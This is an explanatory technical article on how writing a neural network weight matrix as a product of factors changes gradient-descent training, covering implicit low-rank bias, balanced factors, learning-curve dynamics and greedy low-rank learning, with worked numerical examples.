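# How redundant linear factorizations change what neural networks learn

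## What a redundant factorization is and where networks contain one

A redundant factorization writes one weight matrix of a neural network as a product of several matrices, wide enough that the product can still equal any matrix of the original shape. A weight matrix W is a grid of trainable numbers that turns an input vector x into an output vector y = Wx. With two factors, W1 and W2, the layer computes y = W2W1x instead. The factored layer has more numbers to train, but it can compute exactly the same functions, because W2W1 is itself a single matrix, called the product matrix, and can equal any W. The two formulas are different parameterizations of the same set of functions, which means they describe that set using different trainable numbers. They can still give different predictions on new inputs after training on the same data.

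### A small matrix with one entry missing

Suppose the training data fix three of the four entries of a 2×2 matrix W, so that its first row is (1, 1) and its second row is (1, w), with w unknown. The data contain both outputs for the input (1, 0), but only the first output for the input (0, 1). Every value of w fits the data exactly, so training has infinitely many exact solutions. The same is often true of large networks, because they have more parameters than training examples.

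Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss, which measures error on the training data. If we start W at zero and train it directly, w stays at 0 because the loss does not depend on it. This is an instance of a known result about linear regression with squared error. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) recalls that, in this setting, gradient descent started from zero converges to the exact solution with the smallest sum of squared weights.

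Suppose we instead write W as W2W1, where both factors are 2×2 matrices that start at small random values, and train the factors. The missing entry w of the product depends on factor entries that also produce the three known ones, so training them changes w too. Training ends with w close to 1, and smaller starting weights bring it closer. For the new input (1, 1), the directly trained matrix predicts (2, 1), while the factored one predicts roughly (2, 2).

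The data favour neither answer, and the loss contains no penalty that does. Researchers call such a preference among equally good solutions implicit bias, or implicit regularization. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes it to the training algorithm, initialization, parameterization and training path together. In the example, only the parameterization and the starting point differ. The starting points differ because if both factors start at exactly zero, neither receives any gradient and training never begins.

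### Singular values, rank and norms

The answer w = 1 is simpler in the sense that it gives the matrix a lower rank. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of modes. Each mode takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a nonnegative number (the singular value) and sends the result out along one output direction. The modes' input directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are their output directions. The rank is the number of modes whose singular value is not zero. With w = 1, both outputs are the sum of the two inputs, so the matrix needs only one mode, with singular value 2. With w = 0, it needs two, with singular values 1.62 and 0.62.

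The Frobenius norm and the nuclear norm both measure the overall size of a matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of squared singular values. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. A penalty on the nuclear norm sets weak modes exactly to zero, whereas a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm only shrinks them.

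A small change to a matrix can change its rank. At w = 0.99 the matrix has rank 2, although its second singular value is only about 0.005. Experimenters therefore report an effective rank, which varies continuously, but they do not all use the same formula. *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* (Huh, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) divides the singular values by their sum and takes the Shannon entropy of the result, which is 0 when only one mode is nonzero and largest when all modes are equally strong. *Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues, 2021) divides the nuclear norm by the largest singular value, which gives 1 for a single mode. The two candidate matrices have the following values.

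| Measure | w = 0 (W trained directly) | w = 1 (limit for the factors) |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 1.62 and 0.62 | 2 and 0 |
| Rank | 2 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 1.73 | 2 |
| Nuclear norm | 2.24 | 2 |
| Effective rank, Huh and colleagues | 0.59 | 0 |
| Effective rank, Chou and colleagues | 1.38 | 1 |

Among all values of w, 0 gives the smallest Frobenius norm and 1 the smallest nuclear norm, so in this example each parameterization minimizes a different norm. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) cites a 2017 proof of a special case of this pattern, in which factored training reaches the exact solution with the smallest nuclear norm if the matrices describing the measurements commute (the order of multiplying them does not matter). The matrices for the three known entries above do not all commute, so the theorem does not cover even this 2×2 example. Later work on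 deeper factorizations argued for explaining the bias through the dynamics of training instead of through a norm.

Weight decay is an explicit penalty that adds a multiple of the sum of squared trainable weights to the loss, which pulls the weights toward zero. When a single matrix W is trained, weight decay penalizes its squared Frobenius norm. Training two factors W1 and W2 instead penalizes the sum of their squared Frobenius norms, which amounts to a different penalty on their product.

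### Redundant products and bottlenecks

The inner widths of a product are the sizes of the intermediate vectors between one factor and the next. Huh and colleagues state that for the product to still be able to equal every matrix with n inputs and m outputs, every inner width must be at least the smaller of m and n. This is enough for two factors. If the inner width is at least n, W1 can copy the input unchanged and W2 can apply the original matrix W. If it is at least m, W1 can apply W and W2 can copy the result.

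If an inner layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the product can't represent every matrix. It can represent exactly the matrices of rank at most r, where r is the smallest width in the chain (Trager, Kohn and Bruna, 2019, *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*). Trager, Kohn and Bruna call an architecture "filling" if it can represent every matrix and "non-filling" if it can't. In plainer words, a filling architecture is redundant and a non-filling one has a bottleneck.

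In the 2×2 example, an inner width of 1 makes W1 a single row and W2 a single column. Their product has rank at most 1, so w = 1 is the only value that fits the data. A redundant product with inner width 2 ends near the same matrix when trained from small starting weights, but it could also represent w = 0 or w = 7, and it would have fitted a fourth data point that required w = 7. *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal plus Low-Rank Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction between a network that could reach full rank but ends at low rank and one whose rank is limited from the start.

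The difference between redundant products and bottlenecks also affects how training can fail. A bad local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves, even though a lower loss is achievable. Trager and colleagues show that redundant linear products have no bad local minima for any smooth convex loss. For bottlenecks, the guarantee holds for squared error, but other convex losses can produce many bad minima. So if a redundant linear product trained with a smooth convex loss ends at an unusual solution, a bad local minimum cannot be the reason. Training can still stall for a long time near other stationary points, such as the one where both factors are zero.

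### Where networks multiply matrices

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, contains products of matrices in every layer. It represents each token of text (a word or part of one) by a vector of D numbers, where D is the model's width. An attention head moves information between tokens. It multiplies the receiving token's vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and each source token's vector by W_K to get a key and by W_V to get a value. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights and maps the average back to width D through an output matrix W_O.

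Queries and keys affect the result only through the attention score, which depends on the weights only through the product W_KᵀW_Q. The value and output matrices likewise affect the result only through their product, W_OW_V. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analyses attention heads using these two products, but adds that running a model with them multiplied out would be very inefficient.

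Both products are D×D matrices whose inner width is the head dimension, the length of a query or key. The head dimension is usually much smaller than D, which makes both products severe bottlenecks. Elhage and colleagues put typical head dimensions at 1/10 to 1/100 of the model's width, and newer models still fall in or near that range. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) lists a width of 4096 and a head dimension of 128 for Qwen3 8B, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists 7168 and 512 for the larger of its two models. Models use small head dimensions to save parameters. At the Qwen3 sizes, two factors hold about one million numbers, while a full score matrix would hold nearly 17 million.

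The lost functions can be ones a model needs. Kuang, Amsel and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices*, point out that a low-rank head cannot even compute the ordinary dot product of two token vectors as its score. They trained six-layer transformers on in-context linear regression, where the model must predict the next output of an unknown linear function from examples in the prompt. The models failed unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) had earlier linked the limit to sequence length instead. It observed that BERT-large, a language model with width 1024 that was pretrained mostly on 128-token sequences, got worse with more than 8 heads, when the head dimension falls below 128.

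This complicates comparisons between attention trained with W_KᵀW_Q as a single matrix (merged query and key) and as two factors (separate query and key). Replacing an ordinary head's two factors with a full D×D matrix changes the parameterization and also enlarges the set of functions, so a difference in results could come from either. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by studying attention without the softmax. The heads then add up to one bilinear map, and D heads with a head dimension of 1 can express everything the merged version can. This no longer holds with softmax, so the two versions are equivalent only if each head is wide enough for W_KᵀW_Q to be any D×D matrix.

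An embedding followed by a linear layer is also a product of two matrices. The embedding matrix assigns each token a vector of width D, and the layer multiplies this vector by a second matrix, so the inner width is D. In a large language model, the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the first wide layer typically has about 4D units. D is smaller than both, so the product is a bottleneck. In small experimental models, D can be larger than the vocabulary. With 100 symbols and an embedding of width 128, for example, the embedding is redundant because a layer applied directly to the symbols can compute the same functions.

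Stacked linear layers, with no nonlinearity between them, come in both forms. A network built entirely this way is a deep linear network, the standard object of the theory. Huh and colleagues also inserted extra linear layers into ordinary image classifiers, wide enough to be redundant, so that the layers could be multiplied back into one after training. Engineers of large models mostly stack linear maps for the opposite purpose, to save computation or memory:

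- The adaptation method in *LoRA* (2021) freezes a trained matrix and learns an update BA whose inner width r is far below both outer dimensions. Raising r to the full rank of the matrix would turn this bottleneck into a redundant product.
- The larger *DeepSeek-V4* model squeezes each token's 7168 numbers down to 1536 before expanding them into queries for 128 heads, and *Motif 3* (2026) builds its queries by a similar down-projection and up-projection.
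- Kimi K3, a large open-weight model of July 2026, compresses big linear layers outside attention in the same spirit, as Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes.

Some of these stacks are not pure matrix products either. *Motif 3* normalizes the compressed vector before expanding it, and many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so theorems about matrix products apply to these stacks only approximately.

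### Path, function and algorithm

The claim that factorization changes what a network learns can refer to the path of training, the final function or the internal algorithm. Evidence of a change in one is often poor evidence of a change in another.

A changed path means that the network passes through different intermediate states, or reaches the same state at a different time. Zhang and colleagues found that, from small initial weights, the loss of their attention model with merged query and key fell in one abrupt drop, while the loss of the model with separate query and key went through a series of drops and plateaus. Both models ended up performing approximately least-squares regression on the examples in the prompt. In grokking, a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. If factorization only changes when this happens, that is also a change in the path.

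A factorization changes the learned function if outputs differ on some inputs after training, as with (2, 1) and (2, 2) above. This can happen only when the data don't determine a single function. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compared the same two forms of attention and found that the separate form had lower error on new data when there were few training examples relative to D². With ample data, training either form gave nearly the same matrix.

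The claim about the algorithm is the hardest to establish, because internal differences are cheap. Insert any invertible matrix Q and its inverse between two factors, so that W2W1 becomes (W2Q⁻¹)(QW1). The intermediate vectors change and the output does not. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, exploit this freedom to arrange a network's hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant while it continues to solve its task perfectly. Hardly anyone would call that a new algorithm, since undoing Q recovers the old vectors. (The freedom shrinks if the weights must also be as small as possible: then only rotations and reflections of the hidden vectors remain.)

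Different outputs also don't prove that factorization changed the algorithm. The matrices with w = 0 and w = 1 give different outputs on new inputs, but each is a single linear map, and they differ only in one number. To show a change in algorithm, researchers have to find intermediate steps that differ by more than a change of basis, and then show that the network's output depends on them.

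## How splitting a matrix into factors changes each gradient step

Gradient descent computes each step from the derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters it trains, so training a matrix W directly and training its factors produce different steps, even with the same loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to W, written G, is a matrix of the same shape as W. Each entry of G is the rate at which the loss changes as the matching entry of W increases. Training W directly with step size η replaces W with W − ηG at each step.

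### The chain rule for two factors

If W = W2W1, the chain rule gives the gradients of the factors:

gradient for W1 = W2ᵀG

gradient for W2 = GW1ᵀ

Here ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The gradient for each factor is G times the other factor, so a factor close to zero slows learning in the other. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this mutual scaling "dynamical feedback".

Taking one step on both factors and multiplying them out shows what happens to the product:

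new W = W − η(W2W2ᵀG + GW1ᵀW1) + η²GWᵀG

The last term is negligible when η is small. The rest is a gradient step in which the current factors modify G from both sides.

This explains why the missing entry w moved in the 2×2 example even though its entry of G is zero. The factored update to w includes the gradient of the known entry above it times the dot product of the two rows of W2, and the gradient of the known entry to its left times the dot product of the two columns of W1. These dot products are almost never zero, so errors on the known entries change w.

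### A difference that training conserves

Most exact results concern gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, in which the weights change continuously over a time t. (With small steps, t is roughly the number of steps times η.) Gradient flow on two factors conserves the matrix W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ, and the proof takes a few lines:

1. The factors change at the rates dW2/dt = −GW1ᵀ and dW1/dt = −W2ᵀG.
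2. Multiplying the first rate by W2ᵀ on the left gives −W2ᵀGW1ᵀ. Multiplying the second by W1ᵀ on the right gives the same matrix.
3. Adding the transpose to each side turns the first expression into the rate of change of W2ᵀW2 and the second into that of W1W1ᵀ. The two matrices change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant.

The argument uses only the fact that the loss depends on the two factors through their product, so it also works inside a nonlinear network. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) prove the law in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* for any two adjacent layers with no nonlinearity between them, whatever the other layers do. If a ReLU (a function that sets negative numbers to zero) separates the layers, a weaker law holds, in which the sum of squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights stays constant for each hidden unit.

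Factors are balanced if the conserved difference is zero. Balanced factors have the same nonzero singular values, and the output directions of W1 are the input directions of W2, so each mode passes through both factors without mixing with the others. Each singular value of the product is the square of the corresponding singular value of either factor. Identity matrices are exactly balanced, and small random factors are nearly balanced because both terms of the difference are tiny. The difference stays tiny during training, so the imbalance matters less as the factors grow.

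The law holds only approximately for actual gradient descent, because each step changes the difference by an amount proportional to η². For factoring a given low-rank matrix, Du and colleagues prove that the difference stays small if the step sizes shrink slightly faster than 1/√t. The law also requires plain gradients, so optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient entry by entry, generally break it.

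### The flow of the product matrix

When two factors are balanced, W2W2ᵀ equals (WWᵀ)^(1/2) and W1ᵀW1 equals (WᵀW)^(1/2). The factors then drop out of the update, and the product's movement depends only on the product itself. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, derived the general formula for N balanced factors:

dW/dt = −Σⱼ (WWᵀ)^((j−1)/N) · G · (WᵀW)^((N−j)/N), summed over j = 1, …, N

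The matrix WWᵀ scales each output direction of W by its squared singular value σ², and WᵀW does the same for the input directions. Raising either matrix to a fractional power keeps its directions and raises each σ² to that power. For N = 1, both powers are zero, so the formula reduces to the ordinary gradient. For N = 2, it gives the two terms found above.

To see what the formula does, split G into parts that each link one input direction of W to one output direction. With two factors, the multiplier for each part is the sum of the singular values that belong to its two directions:

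- For a part that strengthens or weakens an existing mode, the multiplier is 2σ.
- For a part that links the input direction of an existing mode to an output direction that W does not use yet, it is σ. Existing modes can therefore turn.
- For a part that links an unused input direction to an unused output direction, it is zero. No new mode can arise.

The multiplier in the last case is also zero for larger N, so a mode that starts at exactly zero stays there, even if growing it would steeply reduce the loss. Random starting weights avoid this because they give every mode some small strength.

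The inner widths do not appear in the formula. On a regression task with one output, Arora and colleagues found that hidden layers of width 1 and width 100 gave similar training curves. (Width 1 is already redundant there, because the product has only one row.)

Factoring changes how training responds to the loss at each point, and in general, adding a penalty to the loss can't reproduce this flow. For networks with one output and at least three factors, the 2018 paper proves that no function of W has the factored update as its gradient, provided the original gradient is nonzero at W = 0 and continuous nearby.

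### One mode and its learning curve

The formula is much simpler for a single singular value σ of W. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) show in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* that with N balanced factors, σ changes at N·σ^(2−2/N) times the rate it would under direct training at the same W. The result holds for a broad class of smooth losses.

The scalar case shows where the multiplier comes from. Let σ be the product of N equal numbers a, so that σ = a^N. The gradient for each a contains the product of the other N − 1 numbers, a^(N−1). A small change in that a changes σ by a^(N−1) times as much. Multiplying these two factors and summing over all N numbers gives the multiplier N·a^(2N−2), which equals N·σ^(2−2/N).

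The multiplier on each gradient step is 2σ for two factors and 3σ^(4/3) for three. At σ = 1 the multipliers are 2 and 3, but at σ = 0.01 they are 0.02 and about 0.0065. Factoring therefore speeds up learning for modes with large σ and slows it for modes with small σ, and extra factors widen the difference.

Now take the loss ½(σ − s)², where s is the target strength of the mode. A single matrix follows dσ/dt = s − σ, so σ moves fastest at the start and approaches the target exponentially:

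σ(t) = s − (s − σ₀)e^(−t)

With two balanced factors, the equation becomes dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ). Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, gave its solution:

σ(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/σ₀)

This curve is S-shaped. It starts nearly flat because a small σ makes the multiplier small, then rises fastest at s/2 and levels off near s. The mode reaches half its target at time ln(s/σ₀ − 1)/(2s). A larger target shortens this time, whereas in the single-matrix solution the time scale is the same for every target.

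The table shows when a strong mode (s = 1) and a weak mode (s = 0.2) each reach half their target, starting from σ₀ = 0.01.

| Number of factors | Time for s = 1 | Time for s = 0.2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (W trained directly) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 7.36 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.77 | 15.35 | 4.1 |

A single matrix learns the two modes together. With two factors, the weak mode has reached only 12% of its target when the strong one is halfway, and the strong one is almost finished when the weak one is halfway. Changing the step size would rescale both modes' step counts but leave their ratio unchanged, so it cannot make the two modes learn together again.

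Learning takes longer when the initial value σ₀ is smaller. Reducing σ₀ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the strong mode's learning time to 4.61 with two factors, but raises it to 20.7 with three. The delay grows with the logarithm of 1/σ₀ for two factors and roughly with the cube root of 1/σ₀ for three.

The solution of Saxe and colleagues applies to a whole network if the loss is squared error, the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the factors start out aligned with the modes of the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs. The singular values of that matrix are the targets s. Each mode then follows its own curve, independently of the others. In simulations, linear networks that started from small random weights stayed close to the predicted curves, even though their factors first had to align. A network with a tanh nonlinearity did too, although Saxe and colleagues caution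 that this probably depends on the task.

Nam and colleagues describe a more demanding test on a two-layer ReLU network. The network had to learn many parity tasks, some of which appeared much more often than others. Each task was to determine whether a certain few input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. A model built from these S-shaped curves, calibrated only on the first task, closely matched the times at which the network learned the rest. However, the parity functions were built into the model, so the test supports its account of when the network learns each task but provides little evidence about how the network constructs the functions.

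In the worked example, the data determine W completely, and training ends at the same matrix with one, two or three factors. The number of factors changes only the path, so it affects the result only if training stops early. A factored network that stops at time 4 has learned the strong mode and hardly any of the weak one. When the data don't fully determine W, the difference in speed can also change where training ends, often favouring low-rank matrices.

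### Small, large and unbalanced initialization

The delays in the table depend on the starting factors being small and balanced. If the two factors of a mode have sizes a and b, with σ = ab, gradient flow conserves δ = a² − b², and the speed multiplier is a² + b². Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, write this multiplier as √(δ² + 4σ²). At δ = 0 it is 2σ, as before. If |δ| is much larger than σ throughout training, the multiplier stays close to |δ|, and the mode follows the exponential curve of a single matrix whose step size is |δ| times as large.

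The next table shows the same calculation for two factors. The product starts at 0.01 in every row, so the networks all compute the same function at the start.

| Starting factors a and b | δ | Time for s = 1 | Time for s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0 | 2.30 | 7.36 |
| 0.32 and 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.72 | 4.25 |
| 1.41 and 0.007 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

In the last row, the modes are no longer separated. Nearly all the learning happens in the smaller factor, while the larger one grows by only about a tenth by the time s reaches 1. Researchers call this regime lazy because the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features. In the opposite regime, called rich, the hidden features change substantially.

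*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the corresponding problem for whole matrices. It assumes that W2ᵀW2 − W1W1ᵀ equals λ times the identity matrix, that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the inner width is the smallest one that makes the product redundant. The solution allows any starting directions. For factors that start aligned with the task, the learning curves become S-shaped as λ approaches 0 and exponential as |λ| grows. At large |λ|, the factor with larger weights stays close to a scaled rotation that carries no information about the task, and the other factor acquires the structure of the data.

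Large initialization also removes the S-shape, for a closely related reason. If the starting weights are large and the layers are wide, W2W2ᵀ and W1ᵀW1 can both be close to the identity matrix times a large number c, while the product W2W1 stays modest in size. The update W2W2ᵀG + GW1ᵀW1 is then close to 2cG, which is an ordinary gradient step with a larger step size. Fitting the data requires only small changes relative to the size of the weights, so c stays nearly the same during training.

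The size and balance of the factors are therefore related. The singular values of balanced factors are the square roots of those of the product, so balanced factors with a small product must be small. Large factors with a small product are unbalanced in the matrix sense, even when both have the same Frobenius norm. Large factors can be balanced if the product also starts large. For that case, Dominé and colleagues prove that training ends with a task-structured hidden layer whatever the initial scale. The imbalance, more than the size of the weights, makes these linear networks lazy.

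The scale of the initial weights can change the hidden layer without changing the final function. *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, by Varre, Vladarean and colleagues, studies regression in which each training example supplies all the outputs. W2 starts at zero, and W1 starts at √(2γ) times a matrix with perpendicular directions of equal strength. For every γ > 0, the product converges to the exact solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, as a single matrix does when it starts from zero, but the structure of W1 depends on γ. Suppose the final product has one mode of strength 1. With γ = 0.001, W1 ends with one singular value near 1 and the others at 0.045, so it is close to rank 1. With γ = 10, all of its singular values end near 4.5 and W1 has no visible structure. This result doesn't apply to the 2×2 example because one of its training examples supplies only one of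 the two outputs.

Which factor starts larger can also affect learning. Kunin and colleagues analyse a network with one hidden unit, whose output is a number a times the dot product of a weight vector w with the input. If a is large and w is small, the gradient for w is multiplied by a, so w turns quickly toward the solution and the product follows the path of ordinary linear regression. If w is large and a is small, a adjusts quickly but w hardly turns. The network first fits the data as well as it can along the starting direction of w, which is a lazy phase. A delayed rich phase follows, in which w rotates at a rate proportional to 1/|δ|, where δ measures the imbalance between the factors. This asymmetry disappears in linear networks whose inner width is at least as large as both the input and output dimensions, where a large imbalance in either direction leads to lazy learning.

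Fast feature learning in linear networks requires balanced factors. In ReLU networks, however, Kunin and colleagues found that it can be even faster when the starting weights are small overall but larger in the later layer. They also report that this initialization shortens grokking on modular arithmetic. When a nonlinear unit's incoming weight vector rotates, different inputs activate the unit, and a small vector can rotate a lot by moving only a little. The linear formulas therefore do not carry over to nonlinear networks when the layers are strongly unbalanced.

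### Whether added depth speeds up training

Arora and colleagues argued in 2018 that adding linear layers can speed up optimization, although the worked example suggests that factoring slows training. For a network with one output, W is a single row, and the flow multiplies the gradient by ‖W‖^(2−2/N), where ‖W‖ is the length of the row. It also multiplies the part of the gradient that points along W by a further factor of N. Because W starts near zero, its length and direction reflect its movement so far. The effective step size therefore grows as training proceeds, and the flow amplifies further movement in the same direction, much as momentum does (a standard method that adds past steps to the current one).

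Whether factoring the matrix helps depends on the loss. Suppose a model must fit one large target and one small one, and the loss is the fourth power of the error. The large initial error produces a very large gradient, so only a small step size is stable, and at that step size the small target takes very long to fit. In the factored model, W grows as it fits the large target, which raises the effective step size for the small target just as larger steps become stable. With squared error, the largest stable step size does not depend on the size of the error, so a single matrix does not have this problem.

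The experiments agreed with this reasoning. Arora and colleagues trained linear models with one, two and three layers on a gas-sensor dataset of 2,565 examples with 128 features, choosing the best step size for each model. The deeper models converged much faster with the fourth-power loss but slightly slower with squared error. On the fourth-power loss, three layers trained with plain gradient descent also converged faster than a single layer trained with AdaGrad or AdaDelta, which adapt the step size for each weight. A single layer trained with Adam was considerably faster than any of these, and adding layers under Adam sped up training further, which the theory does not cover.

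Saxe and colleagues had already found that adding factors slows training modestly for squared error. Near a target of s = 1, a mode with N factors approaches its target N times as fast as a single matrix would, so gradient descent needs steps about N times smaller to remain stable. In networks with 2 to 99 weight matrices trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best step size did fall roughly in proportion to 1/N. For networks that started with aligned modes of fixed strength, the number of steps needed levelled off as depth increased.

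The speedup from depth also depends on the starting strength. When Arora and colleagues started deeper models near zero on the fourth-power loss, a four-layer model made no visible progress for about 65,000 steps, and an eight-layer model was still stuck after 100,000. This delay follows from the one-mode equation, in which σ^(2−2/N) is tiny when the strength σ is small and the number of layers N is large. Starting each factor near the identity matrix removed the delay, and the deeper models were again faster than the single layer.

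The paper tests one nonlinear network, a small convolutional MNIST classifier from a TensorFlow tutorial. Replacing each dense layer with two matrices added about 15% to the parameter count and made the training loss fall considerably faster, including with other step sizes and initialization scales. One tutorial network is weak evidence for a general rule about nonlinear models. The evidence for a speed-up is stronger in linear regression, where it requires a loss steeper than squared error and initial weights that are not too close to zero for the network's depth.

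## Why gradient descent on a product tends to find low-rank solutions

When the data don't determine every entry of a matrix, more than one matrix can fit them exactly. The difference in speed between strong and weak modes can determine which one training reaches. A simple example is a 2×2 matrix with three known entries, all equal to 1, trained with squared error and no penalty. It is small enough to follow from start to finish.

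When gradient descent trains a single matrix starting from zero, the missing entry w stays at 0. The general reason, given in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar et al., 2017), is that every gradient is a weighted sum of the measurement matrices. Here each measurement matrix is zero except for a 1 at the position of a known entry, so no gradient changes w.

When two factors start near zero, their product is almost zero at first, so the errors are the known entries, and the negative gradient is the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). Its singular values are 1.62 and 0.62. While the product is tiny, a mode aligned with one of this matrix's singular directions grows exponentially, at a rate of twice the corresponding singular value. In one unit of training time, the stronger mode grows 25-fold and the weaker one at most 3.4-fold. If both start at 0.0001, the weaker is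 at most about 0.003 when the stronger reaches 1.

The strong mode does not yet point in quite the right direction, because it gives w only 0.38 times the value of the top-left entry. But it turns as the remaining errors change, until all four entries are close to 1. The loss is then nearly zero, so almost no gradient remains to make the weak mode grow.

The completion w = 1 has both the lowest rank and the smallest nuclear norm, so this example can't show whether training generally tends toward low rank or small nuclear norm. Researchers argued about that for several years. In the account that has held up best, training follows a step-by-step procedure that usually keeps the rank low.

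### The nuclear-norm conjecture

Gunasekar and colleagues studied matrix sensing, where each observation is a weighted sum of the entries of an unknown matrix X. Matrix completion is the special case in which each observation is a single entry. They restricted X to be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues so that they could write it as UUᵀ and train U. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are also its singular values.

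One experiment used a symmetric 50×50 matrix of rank 2 and 300 random measurements of it, too few to determine its 1,275 free entries. Gradient descent on a full 50×50 U, starting near zero with small steps, still recovered the matrix well. Gradient descent on X itself also fitted the measurements, but recovered the matrix much less accurately. The factored solution's nuclear norm was almost the smallest possible for any solution that fits the measurements exactly. It stayed low even with 25 measurements, which were too few to recover the matrix.

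They conjectured that this is a general law: as the starting weights shrink to zero and the steps become infinitesimal, a full-width factorization converges to the exact solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Their proof covers the case in which the measurement matrices commute, and a single measurement A already contains the idea. Gradient flow then gives

X(t) = exp(sA) · X(0) · exp(sA)

where the number s accumulates the error over time. Suppose A has eigenvalues 2 and 1, and X starts at 0.000001 times the identity. The two modes grow in proportion to e^(4s) and e^(2s), so when the first has reached 1, the second is at 0.001. A smaller start requires a larger s, which widens the gap further. In the limit, everything sits on the top eigenvector of A. That is also the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, because each unit of singular value placed there contributes most to the measurement.

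If the measurement matrices don't commute, the result depends on the order in which the errors act, and the exponential formula fails. Gunasekar and colleagues left open this case, which includes nearly every matrix completion problem.

### More factors, fewer observations

In 2019, Arora and colleagues extended the proof for commuting measurements to any number of factors, showing that the limit has the smallest nuclear norm at every depth. If the conjecture held generally, adding a third factor should not change the solution, but in their experiments it did.

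They completed random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10, using full-width products of two, three and four factors and a starting standard deviation of 0.001. With many known entries, every depth recovered the matrix, and so did explicit minimization of the nuclear norm. With few known entries, the products ended with a higher nuclear norm than explicit minimization did, but a lower effective rank (here the exponential of the entropy that Huh and colleagues use). These differences were larger with three factors than with two, and three factors also recovered the hidden entries more accurately, but adding a fourth made no visible difference.

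The one-mode equation explains why depth matters. Suppose there is a single measurement, whose matrix has singular values 1 and 0.5, and two modes of the product are already aligned with it and start at 0.001. The formulas of Arora and colleagues then give the strength of the weaker mode at the moment when the stronger one reaches 1:

| Number of factors | Weaker mode |
|---|---|
| 1 (W trained directly) | 0.50 |
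| 2 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.006 |

With three or more factors, there is even a limit to how large the weaker mode can grow, however large the stronger one becomes. A single measurement is easy to fit, so training can stop around this point and the weaker mode never catches up, whereas it always did in the earlier example with fully known targets.

The size of the starting weights also matters, mostly for products of two factors. When Arora and colleagues divided the starting standard deviation by 2 and by 4, two-factor solutions moved toward lower rank, while three-factor solutions did not visibly change. They suspect that two factors could match three, but only with starting weights far smaller than is customary. Extra factors also widened the gap between a few large singular values and many small ones on 10,000 film ratings from MovieLens, which were not constructed to have low rank.

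### Learning one rank at a time

These observations fit a procedure that Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, call Greedy Low-Rank Learning:

1. Start from the zero matrix.
2. Find the rank-one piece whose addition, in a tiny amount, lowers the loss fastest. For a symmetric problem, its direction is the top eigenvector of the negative gradient.
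3. Add that piece and run gradient descent on all the pieces so far, until it comes to rest.
4. Stop if the result minimizes the loss. Otherwise return to step 2.

In the 2×2 example, the procedure finishes after one round, at w = 1. The rank rises only when the current rank can't fit the data.

Li and colleagues argue that gradient flow on two factors follows this procedure as the starting weights shrink to zero, for the same reason that the strong mode dominated above. Close to the zero matrix, the gradient is nearly constant, so training repeatedly multiplies the factors by nearly the same matrix, which amplifies its strongest direction the most. Numerical analysts use this effect, called power iteration, to compute top eigenvectors. Once the product has settled at the best rank-one matrix, its other modes are still tiny, and the process repeats with the gradient at the new point.

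They prove the result for the first round, mainly assuming that the gradient at zero has a single strongest direction. If the first round ends at a minimizer of the loss, gradient flow ends there too. For later rounds, they assume that training arrives near each resting point with a large enough component along the direction that grows next. They also tested this numerically on a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries known. They ran ordinary gradient descent from 20 random starts at each size of starting weights, and its path came steadily closer to the greedy path as they reduced that size.

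The resting points are saddles, where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) describe the same sequence in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, for products of any depth and for random starting weights that need not be balanced. They prove that as the starting weights shrink toward zero, training leaves the zero matrix along the path of a network with one unit in each hidden layer. With up to three factors, this happens with probability 1. With more factors, they guarantee only a probability of at least one half, because they could not rule out training getting stuck near zero.

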